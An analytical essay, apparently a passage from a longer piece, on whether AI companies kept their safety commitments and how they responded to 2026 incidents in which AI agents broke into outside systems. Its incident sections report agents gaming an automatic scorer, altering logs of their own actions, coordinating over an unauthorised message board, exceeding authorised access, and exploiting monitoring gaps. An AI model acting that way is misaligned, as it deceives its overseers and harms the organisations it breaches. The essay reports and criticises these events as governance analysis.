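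Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that July with rules along these lines, and it has since fined Meta for not disclosing who was behind some advertisements. Tang says fake celebrity advertisements fell by more than 90%. But Tang had been the minister in charge, and a fall in one type of advertisement does not prove that people lost less money to fraud.

The participants could not compel Facebook to do anything. Their ideas had an effect because a government wanted to act and a legislature could impose fines. The participants may still have made the law easier to pass by showing that ordinary people would accept rules that platforms might call censorship. An opinion poll would probably have been less useful for this. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, the introduction to an interview with Tang, points out that polls give only broad indications of what people think of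 competing proposals.

### Competence, capture and enforcement

Fraudulent advertisements are easier to understand than the risks of AI that automates its own development. Experts disagree about those risks, and a few weekends of briefings will not resolve their disagreement. Supporters of assemblies can reply that evaluators could estimate the danger, and the assembly could decide how much of it people should have to accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research. An assembly would also be too slow for an emergency, but it could set limits in advance and later judge whether officials had respected them.

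Choosing members by lot makes them hard to lobby before they meet, but companies could still influence the people who write the briefings, pick the expert witnesses or fund the process. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* reports that Landemore has also suggested using the companies' own chatbots to ask the public about AI, because the chatbots reach so many people. They could consult a billion people, which no government could easily do, but the companies would run the system that asked the questions and summarised the answers. Someone independent would have to control the wording and be able to inspect the transcripts.

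China's government could also choose or pressure the Chinese members of a worldwide assembly. If it did, Americans would not believe what the assembly said, and the parties would go back to acting alone.

Even an assembly that everyone trusted could not stop a company that ignored it. American voters might support such an assembly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a separate poll of 1,502 registered voters, so a politician who ignored an assembly on AI might lose few votes. Companies that obeyed a call to slow down could also get into trouble, since Austin reports that President Trump threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to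 slow down.

Leaders can break their promises to citizens' assemblies. In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron told 150 citizens chosen by lot that their climate proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The citizens made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many others. An AI company could make a firmer commitment, such as a contract that lets an outside body take the company to court if it releases a model against an assembly's decision. No leading developer is known to have offered such a contract.

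## Have published promises held when keeping them cost money?

Without an enforceable contract, the public has to rely on promises that a company can reinterpret or withdraw. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to publish safety reports, hold back dangerous models, reserve computing power for safety research and stay out of military work. Several of these promises became inconvenient to keep within two years, so readers can compare what the companies wrote with what they did.

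### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. Fortune (2025) notes that Google had also backed a G7 code under which companies report publicly on their systems' abilities and limitations.

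On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no safety results. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, describes what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental", although anyone could use the model for free. Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

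How hard this promise was to keep depends on when Google finished its tests. The company said it had tested the model internally before release. If the results were ready, publishing a six-page card on time would have taken a little staff work, and Google broke a promise that was easy to keep. If they were not ready, keeping the promise could have delayed its best model by up to three weeks. The test dates would show which was the case.

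In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025) and asked Google for a specific timeline for future reports. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the British government's AI Security Institute. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

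The wording of the first commitment gave Google some defence. It required Google to assess risks but not to publish the assessment by launch day, and PauseAI accuses the company only of violating the commitment's "spirit". PauseAI's stronger complaint is that Google would not tell reporters whether governments had taken part in the testing.

Google DeepMind now publishes full safety reports for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and summarises them in its model cards. The lawmakers' criticism may have contributed to this change, but so may new legal requirements. European legal duties began in the month the lawmakers wrote, and California passed its disclosure law a month later. Equally full reports on models that neither law covers would be better evidence that the criticism had worked.

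### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's explanation that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI was advertising it as better than some of its existing models, especially at programming.

The distinction has some merit, because a model no more capable than its predecessors adds little new danger. But OpenAI decides how to apply it. Under the safety framework it published the next day, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settles ambiguous cases, and the promise to publish results covers only "major deployments". Google had used the word "experimental" in much the same way. Each company could say that its promise did not apply, so neither had to admit breaking one.

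After criticism from AI researchers, OpenAI published safety scores for GPT-4.1 when it added the model to ChatGPT in May. According to VentureBeat, the model scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where it did worse than o3 and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Developers had already been building products on the model for a month, and some might have wanted to know its StrongReject score before they started.

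OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub the same month. Criticism plausibly prompted both disclosures, since no law yet required them. They also cost little, because the model was already on sale.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Keeping a promise to hold back a model can cost a company far more than a late report. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The revised *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 instead requires models with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The two rules could lead to the same decision in practice, but the new one has no fixed level for outsiders to check.

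OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new requirements as stronger and clearer. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agrees that the structure is more sensible. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also gave itself permission to respond to a less careful competitor. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, once it has rigorously confirmed the facts. It must then meet three conditions:

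- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) summarised this as OpenAI being willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would handle it through its terms of service and monitoring.

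The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little when a would-be attacker can use another company's model. This holds only in some cases. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests, a rival's stop 40%, and everyone OpenAI refuses tries the rival once. Of 100 people, 5 succeed with OpenAI and 57 of the other 95 succeed with the rival, for a total of 62. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 41%, still more than the rival's, 59 people succeed with OpenAI and about 25 more with the rival, which raises the total to 84.

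The increase disappears if attackers are persistent, because someone who tries the rival's model ten times will almost certainly succeed anyway. OpenAI's first condition is therefore much easier to meet for determined criminals than for people who give up quickly. The condition also depends on the rival's model being as capable and as easy to get as OpenAI's. OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, at a time when strict safeguards may be losing it customers.

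There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It also retained a promise to halt development of any model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, when its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed it. New evidence can justify revising a rule, but a company that does so just as the rule starts to apply also has a strong incentive to make it easier to satisfy.

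### Did Google DeepMind and Meta weaken their promises too?

The reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. The companies' documents support this to different degrees.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in conditions that depend partly on competitors | Yes |
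| OpenAI | Release only if risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release if safeguards sufficiently reduce risk, with an exception for a rival's unsafe release | Yes, though a halt remains for Critical models |
| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or add other protocols | Accept a risk partly by comparing it with risks from competitors' models | Yes, though the original already had an alternative to pausing |
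| Meta | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Apply a set of listed measures | Unclear |

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can count a model's risk as acceptable partly because similar models with few safeguards are already public. It can also count its security as adequate because it matches that of comparable models. Safeguards against misuse have to be adequate before a model's external release, but not before internal use or further development.

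Google DeepMind (2025) had explained its reasoning a year earlier, when it called security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's precautions do much less for society if others don't take them. This is true of some risks, since better security at Google may prevent few attacks if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere. But every company can make the same argument, and then each one's standard depends on what the others do.

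Other parts of Google's framework became stricter. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomes new thresholds that trigger action before a risk becomes severe, and stronger protection against insiders, but criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a release. Google may therefore notice danger earlier, but outsiders have less basis for predicting what it will do next.

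Meta's change is harder to judge. Meta wrote in its earlier framework that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply the measures in a table. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, repeats almost the whole sentence but omits those four words. The measures in the table could still include a stop, so the omission does not prove that Meta abandoned the promise.

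Meta also broadened its thresholds. The test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plot, which could exclude help that a competitor's model already gave. The test is now mainly whether the model would "substantially contribute", which should cover more cases. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the update "more rigorous", which is a fair description of this change.

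All four companies now have more room to continue than the phrase "pause commitment" suggests. Even Anthropic's policy allows it to justify a decision partly by comparing its models and safeguards with competitors'. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if such a comparison plays a major role.

Formal promises to halt development or deployment remained common at other companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 published policies and for halting deployment in nine. Microsoft, for example, promised to pause both if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. But a clear condition can be easy to meet. To meet xAI's release standard on one honesty test, a model must be dishonest less than half the time.

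The companies loosened their wording before any of them had publicly paused under it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google themselves cite competition as the reason, which fits the new clauses' references to other developers. Publicity did little to prevent the changes. Journalists and reviewers criticised them, but customers had no immediate reason to leave over a clause that might never apply.

### The 20% promise

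In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The chips that run safety experiments can also train new models or serve paying customers, so keeping the promise had a direct commercial cost.

Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised amount of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

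OpenAI's wording made the promise smaller than it sounded. If the company had ten times as much computing power in 2027 as in July 2023, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year, so it could have argued in 2024 that most of the allocation was still to come. That argument became much weaker when OpenAI dissolved the team.

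Nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much computing power the team received, and the insiders who could measure it had little power to enforce the promise. OpenAI lost a prominent researcher to a competitor when Leike moved to Anthropic, but his move did not restore the team's computing power. Regularly published figures on the computing power used for safety research, with a fixed definition and an outside check, would have exposed the shortfall earlier.

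Staffing promises are just as hard to track from outside the company. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses its models for catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Military work

The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic went from banning military uses to actively seeking defence partnerships. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" until January 2024. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors. In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons.

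Google's promise had lasted almost seven years. It dated from 2018, when thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Staff pressure led Google to give up revenue by not renewing the contract, but management later changed its mind about the promise that came out of the protest.

Companies can defend these reversals on principle. Google argued in 2025 that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should support national security. Its executives may well have believed this. But the change also gave Google access to a large market that competitors were already entering, so outsiders can't tell from the decision whether principle or money mattered more. A company that turned down profitable defence work after changing its policy would provide better evidence of principle.

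Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Legal obligation cannot explain the refusal, and neither can pressure from the Pentagon, which wanted the opposite. Conviction is a better explanation, but Anthropic had made its limits public, and abandoning them could have angered employees and other customers. Records of what its managers said before the dispute became public would help to separate these motives.

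The limits Anthropic defended also allow a good deal of military use. The Safety Index reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He also said he did not know how the military had used the system, and a company that cannot see what its customer is doing will find it hard to enforce a published limit.

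### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026, less than two months after withdrawing its pause commitment, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model it could have sold, from the general public. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. In tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in almost every major operating system and web browser. It had also written working attacks without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with additional safeguards, to the public.

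This change cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its most capable model. The most straightforward explanation is the danger. If criminals had obtained the model before software companies repaired the flaws, the damage could have been enormous, and much of the blame would have fallen on Anthropic. The promise it had just withdrawn cannot explain the decision, and there had been no public campaign against releasing Mythos.

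That explanation fits both concern for the public and self-interest. Anthropic might have feared lawsuits or government action. Its compliance framework for California's law covers hacking ability, so legal advice may have played a part. A limited release also gave Anthropic valuable relationships with large companies, and would have been attractive if Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer such a big model to everyone.

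Government action was a realistic possibility. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds days after it went on sale. Anthropic had chosen the first delay itself, but the government ordered this one. Officials later restricted OpenAI's Sol model too.

### Other sacrifices Amodei describes

Amodei has given more examples of choices that went against Anthropic's short-term interests. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A month later, he said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, and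 OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

These examples come from an executive who has an interest in presenting his company as principled, and outsiders cannot check most of the sums. Anthropic also sells to businesses that may pay more for a supplier they regard as careful, so its reputation could bring back some of the lost revenue. Even so, the company accepted costs before it could know whether it would recover them. Different evidence would help identify its reasons in each case.

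| Choice | Explanations that compete | Evidence that would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to Mythos | Danger to the public, legal risk, too little computing power | Whether general release had to wait for better safeguards or for more chips |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Conviction, pressure from staff, fear of a public reversal | Private negotiating positions from before the dispute became known |
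| Paying for biological weapons filters | Conviction, its published safety policy, fear of liability | Whether Anthropic kept the filters if competitors removed theirs and no rule required them |
| Cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party | National security, fear that rivals would copy its models | Whether it also cut off customers that posed a security risk but could not become competitors |
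| Holding back Claude in 2022 | Fear of starting a race, doubts about the product | Internal test results and sales forecasts from that summer |

Most of this evidence is in private messages, board papers and financial forecasts. A system card would rarely include it, but a court can order a company to hand it over, and an outside reviewer with enough access could examine it without publishing trade secrets.

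## What changed after companies disclosed serious incidents in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These admissions are the best available test of whether publicity changes what companies do, because the failures were serious, the press covered them heavily, and the companies published enough dates to compare their actions before and after the news. The best-documented break-ins, by OpenAI and Anthropic models, happened during tests of hacking ability, which companies run with fewer safeguards than usual to find out the most a model can do.

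### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 11 days until OpenAI's admission |
| Claude models break into other organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, three cases on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September | At least three months for the earliest |
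| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | Australia's government learned of it in September | Two to four months |
| Other misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents | Mostly May and June | OpenAI, 19 cases by 16 October | Up to about five months for most |

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to disclose it publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried that the attack had affected its data. Two days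 later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to trace the attack to their own agents, and the company admitted its role on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore went public within about a day of discovering that it was responsible, but it had taken much longer to understand what was going wrong. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and took it down. The security staff who repaired it did not know how significant the message board was, and the hacking tests soon resumed.

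OpenAI probably could not have kept its part in the attack secret for long after Hugging Face announced it, but it could still decide how much to explain. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account within three days. Hugging Face then published 23 pages on the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, but Forlini notes that it did not include the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Those instructions could matter, because Anthropic later concluded that its own incidents happened partly because it had told Claude there was no internet access when there was.

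The break-ins by Anthropic's models might never have become public if the company had not looked for them. Two of the three organisations in its first disclosure had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic urged other developers to search their records.

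Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its search of about 141,000 test records had missed a fourth case, and the company found no more when it widened the search to 481 million, Infosecurity Magazine reports. In July, Anthropic blamed a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models, which had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests.

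Australia's government waited longer than Hugging Face to learn whose agent was responsible. Information Age reported in November that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may not have known about the breach for part of that time, so the date it found out would show how much of the delay was a choice.

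Fortune reported a total of 19 OpenAI cases in October. That total includes only the cases OpenAI found and published, so the actual number may be much higher.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at its offices and took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

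Wijk and colleagues corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) had written on 21 July that the agents broke in to get the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some had altered the records of their own actions. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that want to deceive the scorer, but records that agents cannot change would help.

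OpenAI set tight limits on the investigation, which focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The terms also excluded OpenAI's internal inquiry and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could describe their terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported no important cuts beyond those they had marked. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their work does not confirm it.

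METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder. That could take weeks or months. In September, Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR: an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

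### Slower training and closer monitoring

Both companies paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives rewards for good results. Developers rely on this stage to improve their models, so pausing it delays future products.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold eight days later. The company did not say how much the delays cost. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, but the lost research time was probably worth more.

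OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) points out that this increase applies only to the monitored work, not to everything OpenAI runs internally. If monitored work hypothetically made up 40% of OpenAI's internal computing, the total would rise by 8%.

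That is still a large recurring expense, but OpenAI has its own strong reason to pay it. The company calculates that its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR tested the monitoring separately and reported in October that the version in use on 21 July had several gaps that could let an agent avoid detection.

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September, but some was still waiting for manual checks or better monitoring tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

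### Would the companies have acted anyway?

OpenAI's two responses in July allow a rough comparison. After the outage of 4 July, which outsiders didn't know about, the company repaired the service and had restarted its hacking tests by 8 July. After its public admission on 21 July, it interrupted training for weeks. But by then OpenAI had also learned that its agents had gained administrator access to part of its research systems, which any company would want to prevent from happening again. It had also begun stopping the tests on 19 July, before it admitted anything.

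OpenAI also attributed the training pause to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had delayed the model and voluntarily told the White House. Publicity may have lengthened the pause, but OpenAI would probably have slowed down somewhat anyway.

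Anthropic had made similar trade-offs earlier in the year without a public incident prompting them. In February it discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

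Anthropic described all this on 31 August, when it had a strong incentive to appear careful, and outsiders cannot check most of it. But the account also includes embarrassing details. Anthropic had accidentally trained some models on their own private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In its security work, it also overlooked tests run by outside partners, which were the subject of the July disclosures.

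Publicity had its clearest effect on a competitor. Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the search that uncovered its own break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April (Willison, 2026). That search led to the pauses, a burdensome change that required no threat or punishment. OpenAI's account was enough to suggest that Anthropic might have the same problem, which fits well with Cotra's argument that developers can learn from each other's published evidence.

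### Anthropic's six-week release delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it. He wrote that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic has also given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access". It plans to try waiting two weeks before using its best models to train new ones.

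The delay probably costs Anthropic revenue, which averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a new model would have raised sales by 5%, a hypothetical figure, Anthropic would lose about $390 million in sales over six weeks without it, although some customers would spend the money later. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely.

It is much less clear that publicity caused the delay. Anthropic said it was delaying because of a weakness it had found itself, and in April it had restricted Mythos over a similar danger without any public campaign. But this decision came after a summer of break-ins and a midterm election in which many voters turned against the AI industry, and after the leader of the House Democrats had promised regulation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. A harmful release would have been unusually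 expensive then, so even a company that cared only about money might have waited.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way publicity can work. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to him, those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but he names no company that changed its conduct for this reason.

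The length of the delay is a poor measure of caution. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after OpenAI's August pause that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed number of weeks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). If Anthropic's filters are still inadequate in January and a rival has released a better model, another delay would be stronger evidence of caution than the first.

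### California's lawsuit

California made the most direct attempt to penalise anyone for the July attack. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state is seeking civil penalties and an injunction that could require OpenAI to change its practices.

In this case, public disclosure supported the state's use of its legal power. The state already knew about the attack from public statements, even though its incident-reporting law had not required a report. It can also use what OpenAI has published since, including the admission that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The lawsuit will take up OpenAI's management time and lead to legal expenses whatever the result, but any larger consequences depend on the court.

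If a frank report helps the state sue, lawyers at other companies may be tempted to recommend shorter ones. Anthropic's search for unnoticed break-ins would look particularly unwise to them, because the victims might never have complained. Companies would have less reason to stay silent if failing to disclose were also illegal, or if courts reduced penalties for companies that disclosed promptly.

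### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

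The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs confidentiality rules even when its staff work with an evaluator, but a breach of those rules could still have involved information the public ought to know. Seeing the messages, and how OpenAI had explained its rules beforehand, would help settle the matter. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders. California's whistleblower protections offer them limited reassurance, because they do not list private evaluators such as METR. Anthropic's September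 agreement partly solves this problem by permitting staff in advance to share confidential information.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning that their best models were dangerous and needed regulation. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies also appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety rules (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Both companies wanted capital and were expected to sell shares. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned that month and called for a pause, both companies used the occasion to advertise their own precautions.

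Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

The warnings can be both self-interested and correct. The July attack showed that there was a real danger that agents might escape control. The experts' concern is more persuasive when applied to the remedies. A developer that describes the problem, proposes the rules and offers its existing practices as the model is likely to favour rules it can already meet. Its competitors, its customers and the people harmed by its products might choose different rules.

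### A standards body without government oversight

The same difficulty affects a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to create an AI safety standards body. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Such a body could help with the competitive problem that companies often cite. If all three agreed to monitor every training run, none would fall behind the others by paying for the extra computing power. Engineers who work on these systems also know more about them than most officials do, and an industry group can revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law.

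But with no government supervising it, the body would answer mainly to its founders, who could presumably withdraw their money or cooperation if it made a decision they disliked. Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, it would need binding power over expensive decisions, such as delaying a release. Its members could sign contracts letting it impose penalties, most of its directors could come from outside the industry, and it could publish its findings against named companies. Smaller developers would also need a say, because standards written by three rich companies could be too expensive for them to meet.

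Amodei has proposed giving a federal agency, which would answer to elected officials, the power to require a pause. But President Trump has dismissed talk of the risks as a "HOAX", and an agency under his administration might never use that power. An industry body could act when the government refuses to, but residents of a country whose health portal an AI agent has breached would have no vote in that body and no right to an explanation.
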